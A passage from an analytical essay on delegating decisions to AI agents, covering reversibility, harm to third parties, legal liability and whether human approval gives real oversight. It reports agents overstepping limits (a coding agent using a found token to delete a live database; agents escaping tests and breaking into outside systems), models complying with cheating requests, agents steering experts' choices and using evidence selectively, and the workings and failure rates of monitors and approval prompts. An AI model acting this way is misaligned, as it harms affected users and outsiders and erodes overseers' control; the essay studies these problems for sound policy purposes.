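The time-travel rule is artificial and wouldn't apply to an office agent, but the mistakes had a simple remedy. When Zhang attached the same reminder to every record, saying that reading it could make some changes impossible, the error rates for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet fell to between 1% and 6%. The reminder didn't identify the dangerous record, so the models could evidently work that out, but they didn't do so reliably without being reminded. This is a reason for principals to put a warning on each tool instead of relying on a general instruction to be careful.

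### Objections to relying on reversibility

Strictly speaking, nobody can undo an action completely. Even a cancelled booking leaves a record and takes up someone's time. Waghmare and Sufi found that creating a certain kind of table in a database program and then deleting it left an empty internal table behind. But an AI system can reasonably act without asking first even if the undo is imperfect. In the database example, the cost of undoing a mistake only has to be below 3.3, and an empty table adds almost nothing to that cost.

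The objection applies more strongly to labels. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Only 75 of the reviewed labels matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. A label of "reversible" doesn't show those assumptions, so a principal should record them alongside it.

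Waiting can also do permanent harm. If an agent sees an intruder copying customer records on a Saturday night, an engineer's answer on Monday comes too late. The OECD notes more generally that a policy's costs can be irreversible, as well as its benefits. Krakovna and colleagues saw a flaw of this kind in their own baseline, which compares an agent's actions with doing nothing. A car on a winding road will crash if the agent does nothing, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

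Without a backup, asking is worth 7 minus all its downsides, including harm from the delay. Deleting at once is worth 1, so the agent should ask unless those downsides add up to more than 6. If the only danger is that the opportunity will disappear, asking is still better as long as the chance of losing it is below about 71%. Waiting is therefore a good default for tidying up storage but a bad one for stopping an intruder, where delay does more harm.

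Often the agent can take a temporary step that keeps both options open. It could suspend the suspicious account and ask whether to delete it, or pay a small fee to hold a fare overnight. A small step can also produce the information needed to decide. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the facts would emerge whether or not anyone built on the land. But the best way to find out whether a database is still in use may be to switch it off for a week and see whether anyone complains.

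The hardest objection to answer is that reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change. If an agent deletes one of ten backups, the company can replace it from the other nine. The agent can justify eight more deletions the same way, but the next one destroys the last copy. Small chances of failure also add up. If each of 50 changes has an independent 99% chance of a clean reversal, the chance of reversing them all is only about 61%. An organisation can also hand over its work one harmless task at a time until its staff no longer remember how to take it back.

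Software can catch some of these sequences by keeping track of what an agent has already done. Reading a private file changes nothing, but once an agent has read it, an ordinary message can disclose it. The guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested therefore treats any outgoing message as irreversible after the agent has read data, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs in which attackers had tricked an agent, and the guard would have paused the harmful action in all 29 cases they could trace. A simpler rule that paused only actions that change something would have caught 18. The other 11 were caught only because the guard treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can contain private data. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. Both would have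 interrupted the user about three times in every two runs.

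## What is owed to people who never agreed to the delegation?

A user who approves an agent's outgoing message can accept the risk that it leaks the user's own data. But if the agent has just read a file about the user's customers, the user is also accepting a risk for those customers, who were never asked. Principals can consent only for themselves, so a limit based on how large a loss the principal can bear leaves out losses to everyone else.

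### A $10 gain and a $200 risk

An externality is an effect of a decision on someone who had no part in making it. Suppose an agent that looks after a homeowner's garden can postpone the removal of a dead branch. Postponing saves the homeowner $10 but creates a 10% chance that the branch falls on a neighbour's car and does $200 of damage. The neighbour's expected loss is 0.1 × $200 = $20, so the two together are $10 worse off on average. If nobody makes the homeowner pay for the car, the homeowner gains $10 whether or not the branch falls.

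No spending cap would stop the agent from postponing the work, because postponing it costs nothing. Even a homeowner unwilling to lose a dollar would have no financial reason to object.

If postponing saves $30 instead, the two households together gain $10 on average, but the neighbour still expects to lose $20. The homeowner could offer the neighbour $25 to accept the risk, which would leave both better off on average. With a saving of only $10, the homeowner can't afford any offer that the neighbour should accept. Asking for consent therefore tends to allow the risks worth taking and block the rest. But the neighbour can only consent if they know about the branch, and people often don't know that an agent has made a decision that affects them.

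If the homeowner has to pay for the damage, postponing costs $10 more than it saves, so the homeowner has a reason to remove the branch. But if the neighbour's chance of claiming successfully is q, postponing still saves the homeowner money on average when $20 × q is less than $10, or when q is below 50%. It could easily be that low, because a stranger has to discover that an agent caused the harm and whose agent it was.

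### Whether conscience is enough

Many homeowners would remove the branch even without the threat of a claim, because they would feel bad about the car. Experiments suggest that delegating to a machine weakens this kind of restraint.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. Each report paid one cent per spot, so ten honest reports earned about 35 cents on average and ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways.

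| How participants made the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 participants, made delegation optional. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first study. The researchers suggest that someone who writes "report a six when I roll a two" has to face the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. This explanation doesn't cover the fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected.

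In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But the machines were much more likely to comply with requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79%, while most human agents refused, although they lost money by refusing.

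The fourth study used a tax game in which cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross. On average, principals asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Machines complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two games, humans complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating.

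These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates may not tell us much about current agents. The stakes were also tiny. But the results on how people give instructions don't depend on the model, and they give little reason to expect principals to set limits that protect strangers. A principal who tells an agent to "get the best price you can" can profit from a lie without having asked for one.

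The most effective safeguard in the experiments was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, which the researchers added to the end of each principal's instructions. General reminders about fairness worked less well. A principal who wants to cheat has no reason to add such a ban, so the company that provides the agent would have to do it. Competition might discourage the company from doing so. In a supplementary study, principals who could choose an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

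### When an outsider can hold the principal to a deal

If principals have little reason to protect outsiders, the law can give them one. The oldest rules on the subject come from the law of agency, which courts developed for human delegates. Suppose a restaurant owner employs a clerk to buy wine:

1. The owner tells the clerk to spend at most $500 per order. This instruction gives the clerk actual authority to place orders up to that amount and to do whatever the job requires, such as arranging delivery.
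2. The owner also gives the clerk a job title and a company email address, and pays for the clerk's orders. A supplier can see all this, but not the $500 limit.
3. The clerk orders $800 of wine. From what the owner has said and done, the supplier reasonably believes that the clerk may place the order, so the clerk has apparent authority.
4. The supplier can hold the owner to the order. The owner can then take up the extra $300 with the clerk.

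The rule protects the supplier because the supplier can't see the owner's private instructions to the clerk, while the owner chose the clerk, profits from the clerk's deals and could have disclosed the limit in one email. A supplier who knew about the limit, or had good reason to suspect one, would lose the protection.

A spending cap in an agent's settings is private in the same way. It may stop the agent from overspending, but if it fails, a seller who never saw it can still argue that the deal is binding. A signed mandate protects the principal better if the seller can read it, because a seller who has seen a $500 maximum can't easily claim to have thought the limit was higher.

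Instructions are rarely as clear as the clerk's. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't say which platform to use, which customers to target or how to market the products. The law requires a human agent to interpret such an instruction reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. Kolt uses these rules as a guide to the problems AI agents raise but doesn't claim that they apply directly to software.

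Agency law may not apply to AI systems, because a legal agent has to be a person. The law firm Cripps argues in *Artificial acceptance* that an AI system is an instrument through which its user acts. On that view, the user is bound by lawful terms the system accepts, even without having seen them, if the seller took reasonable steps to disclose them. *Delegating to Machines* says that in the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted, recognises contracts that electronic agents form without any person knowing about them. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) says that apparent authority remains a useful analogy for chatbots, because the test is whether customers can reasonably treat the chatbot as the company's own channel.

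None of these approaches makes it easy for principals to disown a deal. The instrument view may be even harsher on them than agency law, because under it there is no separate delegate they could accuse of exceeding instructions.

An outsider can still demand only what they could reasonably have believed was genuine. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a British shop whose chatbot gave a customer a code for 80% off. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid. To enforce the discount, a customer would have to show that it had seemed genuine, which would be much easier for 10% than for 80%.

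### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling about a chatbot's promise, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), didn't rely on apparent authority. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. He paid C$1,630.36 for two flights. The airline then refused the discount because its policy, which was described on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded applications after travel.

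The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the chatbot's answer as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

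The choice of rule could matter in a later case. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care. That defence wouldn't help against a claim based on apparent authority, which depends on what the customer could reasonably believe.

A Chinese court reached a different result in a dispute over a chatbot's promise. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked an AI platform's chatbot about a university, and it gave the wrong location for the main campus. It insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court decided that the promise didn't express any legal intent and that the developer wasn't liable, as Li (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. Besides the difference in legal systems, Air Canada's chatbot was describing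 the airline's own fares on the airline's own website, while Liang's was answering a question about a university the developer didn't run.

But a company can also be liable for what its AI says about other matters. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google responsible for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. The Canadian tribunal had similarly seen no reason why customers should check one part of Air Canada's website against another.

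These cases concern what a chatbot said, but an August 2026 ruling concerns what an agent did. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon. Amazon told the company to keep the assistant off its site, sued under the main US hacking law and won a preliminary injunction, which the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned. Under that law, a plaintiff must show, among other things, that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the person accessing Amazon was the user.

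McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges ruled only on access under the hacking laws. They left open whether Perplexity is liable in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Calling the agent a tool therefore doesn't excuse everyone behind it, and it may leave the user more exposed. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, adds that a company that gives its users' agents enough help might itself become the legally responsible actor, though nobody yet knows where that threshold lies.

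Hacking law may not make anyone liable if no human intended the intrusion. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests, in some cases after prompts wrongly told them their environment was simulated. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that neither company is likely to have violated the hacking law, partly because no person decided to break in. An outside company seeking compensation would probably have to base its claim on something other than intent, such as carelessness.

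### Who should pay

Suppose an agent stays within its spending limit but buys the wrong thing. Wagman lists five parties that might bear the loss and says that no rule currently decides among them. Each could have done something to prevent it:

| Party | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| User | Given a clearer instruction |
| Agent's developer | Built the agent to ask when an instruction is ambiguous |
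| Merchant | Stopped its own agent from pushing worse terms |
| Platform that ranked the options | Ranked them by the user's priorities |
| Payment firm | Checked the purchase against the mandate |

Wagman suggests settling the question in advance, for example by placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chips. It made whichever party hadn't adopted them responsible for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave that party a strong reason to upgrade.

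Suppose a million people use an agent with a confusing permission prompt. One in a thousand misunderstands it and exposes a stranger to $200 of harm, for a total of $200,000. The users could prevent this by each spending an extra minute on the prompt, but at $15 an hour their time would be worth $250,000. If the developer could rewrite the prompt for $20,000, then under the rule the developer should bear the loss. But if one user types the wrong delivery address, that user should bear the loss, because they could have prevented the mistake with almost no effort.

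Responsibility for real failures is often harder to assign. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login details. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, the cloud provider could have required a second confirmation, and the agent's developers could have restricted its use of login details it wasn't given. These precautions all seem easy, but a rental business that depended on the database could have taken none of them.

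Wagman's five parties don't include an outsider like that, who bears the loss unless one of the five has to pay. This is another reason to settle liability early. Wagman expects the companies now writing payment standards to settle it badly, because each would prefer the loss to fall on another.

Kolt similarly considers who could have prevented the harm, but also who has the resources to repair it. A student whose agent injures someone may have been able to prevent the accident easily but may not be able to pay for the injury. Kolt also warns against applying agency law without changes. Principals tend to be less liable for delegates they don't control, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less.

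Under a negligence standard, a principal is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether that standard is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

The dead branch shows why it may not be. Suppose the agent can spend $4 on a rope that reduces the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%. This lowers the neighbour's expected loss from $20 to $8, so buying the rope counts as reasonable care. Postponing the removal then saves the homeowner $6 after the cost of the rope, but the neighbour still expects to lose $8, so together they are $2 worse off. Under negligence, a homeowner who buys the rope owes nothing if the branch falls, and so gains by postponing. Under strict liability, which requires payment regardless of care, the homeowner would expect to lose $2 by postponing, and so has the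 branch removed.

Strict liability therefore suits agents that remain somewhat dangerous even with good supervision. One drawback is that a neighbour who expects full compensation has less reason to park elsewhere. Liability could also be limited to foreseeable harm, as agency law generally does for principals. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is hard to predict.

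### Harms that money can and can't repair

Liability works best when the harm is financial. Air Canada could return what Moffatt had overpaid, and if it had done so months earlier, he would have been little worse off. A principal who is able and willing to repay outsiders can therefore let an agent take some risks with their money, such as the risk of misquoting a small refund.

Safety is different, because compensation can't restore someone's health. If an agent saves a landlord money by hiring the cheapest electrician for a rented flat, the tenants bear the danger. The landlord could require the agent to hire only licensed electricians, and software can check their licences against an official register.

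Privacy losses, like Robb's loss, are permanent. Liability does little to prevent them, because the customers whose file the agent read can't claim for a leak that nobody reports. The principal could instead block the agent from sending customers' details to any address outside the company.

A damaged reputation can be partly repaired. If an agent checking references wrongly reports that a job applicant was dismissed for theft, the employer can correct the report, but the job may already have gone to someone else. The applicant is the easiest person to check the claim with, because they can dispute it at once. The agent should therefore have to show adverse findings to the applicant before the employer acts on them.

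People can also lose something when they don't know they're dealing with a machine. The buyer in the Muse sale acted on an automatic "Yep I'm here!" that he might have questioned had he known nobody typed it. Perplexity's assistant posed a similar problem for Amazon because it didn't send text identifying itself as an agent. Techdirt points out that ordinary browsers and privacy tools hide the software's identity every day, so doing so isn't necessarily dishonest.

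Telling outsiders that they are dealing with an AI agent is easy, but it doesn't transfer the risk to them. Kolt describes proposals for identifiers that would provide this disclosure. In the Air Canada case, the parties agreed that Moffatt hadn't been chatting with an employee, and the airline still had to pay.

### Nearly everything affects somebody

An agent could do almost nothing if it needed consent from every third party its actions might affect. Buying the last seat on a train prevents another traveller from having it, and negotiating a lower price leaves the seller with less money.

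Part of the answer is that the principal gains what the other person loses, whether that is the traveller's seat or the seller's money, while nobody gains from the dent in the neighbour's car. People in a market also expect such losses. A seller who lists a keyboard expects low offers and has in effect agreed to receive them.

This consent by custom has limits. The customs grew up among people, who have limited time and patience. A restaurant that publishes its phone number invites calls from people who want a table, but it hasn't agreed to hold tables for an agent that books at 50 restaurants and cancels 49 of the bookings an hour before dinner. Custom also can't replace consent that someone has expressly refused. Amazon's refusal to admit agents is a difficult case, since a shop may have a commercial interest in keeping out software that ignores its promotions. A person who refuses to have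 their address passed on has a much stronger claim to have that refusal respected.

A principal could also ignore harms below some level of severity, as most people do in daily life, but the limit has to consider the total harm as well as the harm to each person, because agents can repeat a small harm many times. A message that wastes ten seconds of each recipient's time is trivial if it goes to one person, but wastes about 2,800 hours if it goes to a million. Kolt gives a less visible example, in which competing vendors' agents learn to collude on prices. Each customer might lose only a few cents and have no reason to complain.

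Insurance suits risks that are too serious to ignore but too unlikely to justify a ban. If an insurer charges the homeowner the full expected loss of $20 for postponing the removal of the branch, the homeowner postpones when this saves $30 but not when it saves $10. The premium has the same effect as bargaining with the neighbour, and the neighbour doesn't have to know about the branch beforehand. But as Wagman notes, an insurer can price the risk only if the law makes clear who is liable. The premium also has to depend on what the agent is allowed to do, or the homeowner pays the same for a careless agent as for a careful one. And insurance pays only money, so it is a poor remedy for a leaked address or an injury.

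A principal can reasonably let an agent act alone when the people affected would expect that kind of effect, the total harm is small, and someone can compensate them. Otherwise, the principal's approval may not be enough, because the principal can't consent for anyone else. If a party venue wants the other families' phone numbers, the agent should ask those families before sharing them.

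## Does sending a decision to a human keep it in human hands?

An approval threshold works only if a human makes the decision when the agent stops to ask. But the person who answers often knows only what the agent has told them, and may click "approve" without reading even that.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. It argues that real authority goes to whoever has the information.

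In their model, a principal and a subordinate consider several projects that look alike at first, some of which would be disastrous. The principal and the subordinate may each find out what the projects are worth, or may not. If the principal finds out, she picks the best one for her. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because she would do worse by picking blindly. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

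Let E be the probability that the principal finds out and e the probability that the subordinate does. Let B be the principal's gain from her favourite project, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Her expected gain is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of finding out.

Suppose a manager's best option is worth $1,000 and an AI agent's favourite is worth $600 to her on average. The agent understands the options 90% of the time, and she has time to look into 20% of the decisions. Her expected gain is $200 + $432 = $632, before the cost of her time. She approves every project, but her own judgement settles only 20% of the decisions. The agent settles 72%, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to propose a project.

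The manager has good reason to approve a proposal she hasn't looked into, since approving is worth $600 on average and refusing is worth nothing. But a log of her approvals would look the same whether she had studied every proposal or none.

Aghion and Tirole found that a principal loses real authority when she oversees too many people or has to decide quickly. Human subordinates compensate for some of this loss by putting more effort into finding good projects when their boss is unlikely to overrule them. In the model, a firm should even overload its managers somewhat. An AI agent presumably doesn't search harder when its manager is busy, so a company that overloads people with agents' requests loses control and gets little in return.

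### Choosing what the manager sees

An agent gains more control over a decision if it also selects the options. Suppose a manager asks it for a shortlist of three suppliers out of 40. She chooses freely among the three, but the agent alone rejected the other 37. She would have to repeat its search to know whether they included the best supplier.

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to such systems and argues that they can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Park adds that the manager's company may not control a system's leanings, because the vendor set them in training. In Park's experiments with a Llama model, the version the vendor had trained to follow certain values was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to.

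Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when coding agents were free to choose which company's AI development kit to use in a program, Claude chose the kit from its maker, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time. OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's kit essentially every time. A manager who approves the finished program may never learn that the agent chose between kits.

An agent can also bias the evidence. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents analysed the same numbers under different descriptions. Their conclusions shifted towards what they already believed, and some agents ran extra analyses or used evidence selectively until the results supported that belief.

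*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty specialists in causal analysis used a coding agent to estimate whether an advisory programme had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive, and then recommended expanding or ending it. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

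Participants followed the agent's preference 86% of the time across the four choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

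Both options were always defensible, so the trial doesn't show that experts accept bad advice. The agent also had large benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The study was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But the agent's effect on the four analytical choices was too large for these weaknesses to explain. Although the specialists had formal authority over every choice, a coin flip decided most of them.

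Researchers had seen similar behaviour long before AI agents existed. One example is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for oneself. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the tool. In another study, researchers manipulated the listing prices they showed to estate agents and undergraduates. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by appointing a more senior approver.

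### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise agents in real use. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) made by its customers' agents. About 73% of the calls seemed to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

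The 73% figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The two averages also don't show whether a human was involved in the irreversible actions, which matter most. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

Anthropic also studied users of Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

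This resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal overrules him later if the loss is large enough to justify intervening. It suits programming, because people can test code before they release it and usually restore an earlier version, but it doesn't suit irreversible actions.

The rise in interruptions is also weak evidence of careful supervision. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, but another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

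### Approving by reflex

Claude Code users approve nearly all the permission prompts they receive. Anthropic put the rate at 93% in March 2026 (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and at 97% in August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). It attributes this to approval fatigue, its term for the reflexive approval that also worried Meta's executives.

The 97% approval rate can't prove that users approve commands without checking them, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, so they don't approve everything they see.

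To measure how much reviewers miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

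The testers might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. And Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert, and real mistakes are often less obvious than the planted commands.

Evidence from real sessions shows a similar pattern but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

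### How much a reviewer has to catch

In the earlier example of the database without a backup, asking the engineer was worth 6 and deleting at once was worth 1, where each unit is $100. That assumed she would catch every mistake. Suppose instead that she catches a share d of the bad deletions and never rejects a good one. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − d) × 20 − 1 = 6d.

Asking therefore beats acting alone only if 6d exceeds 1, so she must catch more than one sixth of the bad deletions, or about 16.7%. The table shows how much the catch rate matters, using rates from Anthropic's experiment, although deleting a database is a different task from the one tested there.

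| Reviewer | Share of bad actions caught (d) | Value of asking | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 100% | 6.00 | 1 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 1.02 | 1 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 0.82 | 1 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.30 | 1 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0.00 | 1 |

An inattentive reviewer can therefore be worse than none, because the company pays for the delay and most of the mistakes still go through. The one-sixth threshold changes with the expected loss from mistakes and the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when d times that loss exceeds that cost, so a two-second prompt can be worthwhile even if the reviewer rarely catches anything. If the mistake would cost $1 million, even a poor reviewer is worth asking, though the company should want a much better one.

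Reviewers also reject good actions. If the engineer rejects a share f of the good deletions, asking her is worth 6d − 7f. An engineer who decided by tossing a coin would catch half the mistakes but also reject half the good deletions, so asking her would be worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. A high rejection rate is thus no better evidence of judgement than a high approval rate.

### More prompts, less safety

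After a mistake, a worried principal may lower the approval threshold so that more decisions need review. If the extra requests wear the reviewer out, more mistakes can get through.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, of which 10 are bad. The threshold sends the 20 riskiest to a reviewer, including 8 of the bad ones. If she catches 17% of those 8, she stops 1.36 bad actions a day on average.

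If the principal lowers the threshold until all 200 actions need approval, she still catches 17% of the bad actions among the first 50 requests, but only 5% after that. If the 10 bad actions are spread evenly through the day, she stops about 0.8 of them (2.5 × 0.17 + 7.5 × 0.05). That is about 40% fewer than she stopped with the higher threshold, even though she answers ten times as many requests.

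This result depends on the original threshold selecting the right actions. If the threshold were a spending limit and the mistakes had little to do with price, the 20 largest purchases might include only one of the 10 bad actions. The reviewer would stop 0.17 bad actions a day, and lowering the threshold would help. Replacing the spending limit with a rule that picks out the dangerous actions would help more.

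People who receive too many prompts may also turn them off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule letting some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. The software company Gusto adopted automated review because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Robb's "Allow Always" setting was a milder version of the same choice.

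### Testing the reviewers

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines how much AI companies rely on agents to do and check their own research. The November report, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that humans review less than 0.01% of the agents' internal activity. At Anthropic, for example, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so staff review roughly one in every one to two million.

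That share is not alarming in itself, since nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week and a good filter would leave few that deserved attention. But the arrangement depends on reviewers recognising the problems they see, and Pistillo and colleagues say that no company has published a test of whether they do.

Reviewers also need to be able to act in time. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at 50 a week would take almost two years, although staff would presumably speed up in an emergency. In one incident at OpenAI, a person began reviewing an agent's behaviour three minutes after a monitor flagged it, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours.

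Pistillo and colleagues propose testing human judgement directly. A company would plant flawed proposals among the real ones its agents submit for decisions reserved for humans, and report how many the humans override. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Similarly, clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results regulators already know.

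Any company could use the same test to estimate d for its own approvers. If employees approve an agent's purchases, for example, the company could occasionally insert an order for the wrong quantity and cancel it if someone approves it. It should also count how many good proposals the approvers reject, or someone who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

A small test can mislead. If an approver catches 4 of 20 planted mistakes, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could easily be above or below one sixth. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that people tend to be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work.

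### Making approval worth asking for

Companies can improve approval by asking fewer and better questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which Claude Code shows its whole plan and the user can edit it before work starts. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a long series of individual commands. The figure doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans, because a user may reject a safe plan as a matter of taste.

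A plan can still leave out the dangerous detail. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies. The software should therefore ask again before an irreversible step. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's February sample, this would add about eight prompts per thousand actions.

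Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, an uninformed principal approves whatever the subordinate proposes. They note that if a plausible project would lose money, she can instead withhold approval until he provides verifiable evidence that his proposal isn't that project. In the database example, the engineer could require a log showing when anyone last used the data.

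Showing reviewers the proposed action before the agent's argument for it may also help. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that exceeded the user's request.

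According to IT之家, the researchers who ran the trial with 50 specialists suggest that agents either present the best case for both sides or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because participants often changed their minds when the agent disagreed. But if the software recorded the user's initial view, a company could see how often its approvers abandon it.

A reviewer also needs enough time to refuse. Someone with an hour for approvals can spend three minutes on each of 20 requests but only 18 seconds on each of 200. Companies have a strong incentive to cut this time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude sessions at the company spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that wants its reviewers to make real decisions should limit requests to what they can read, treat silence as a refusal and avoid penalising people for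 delays.

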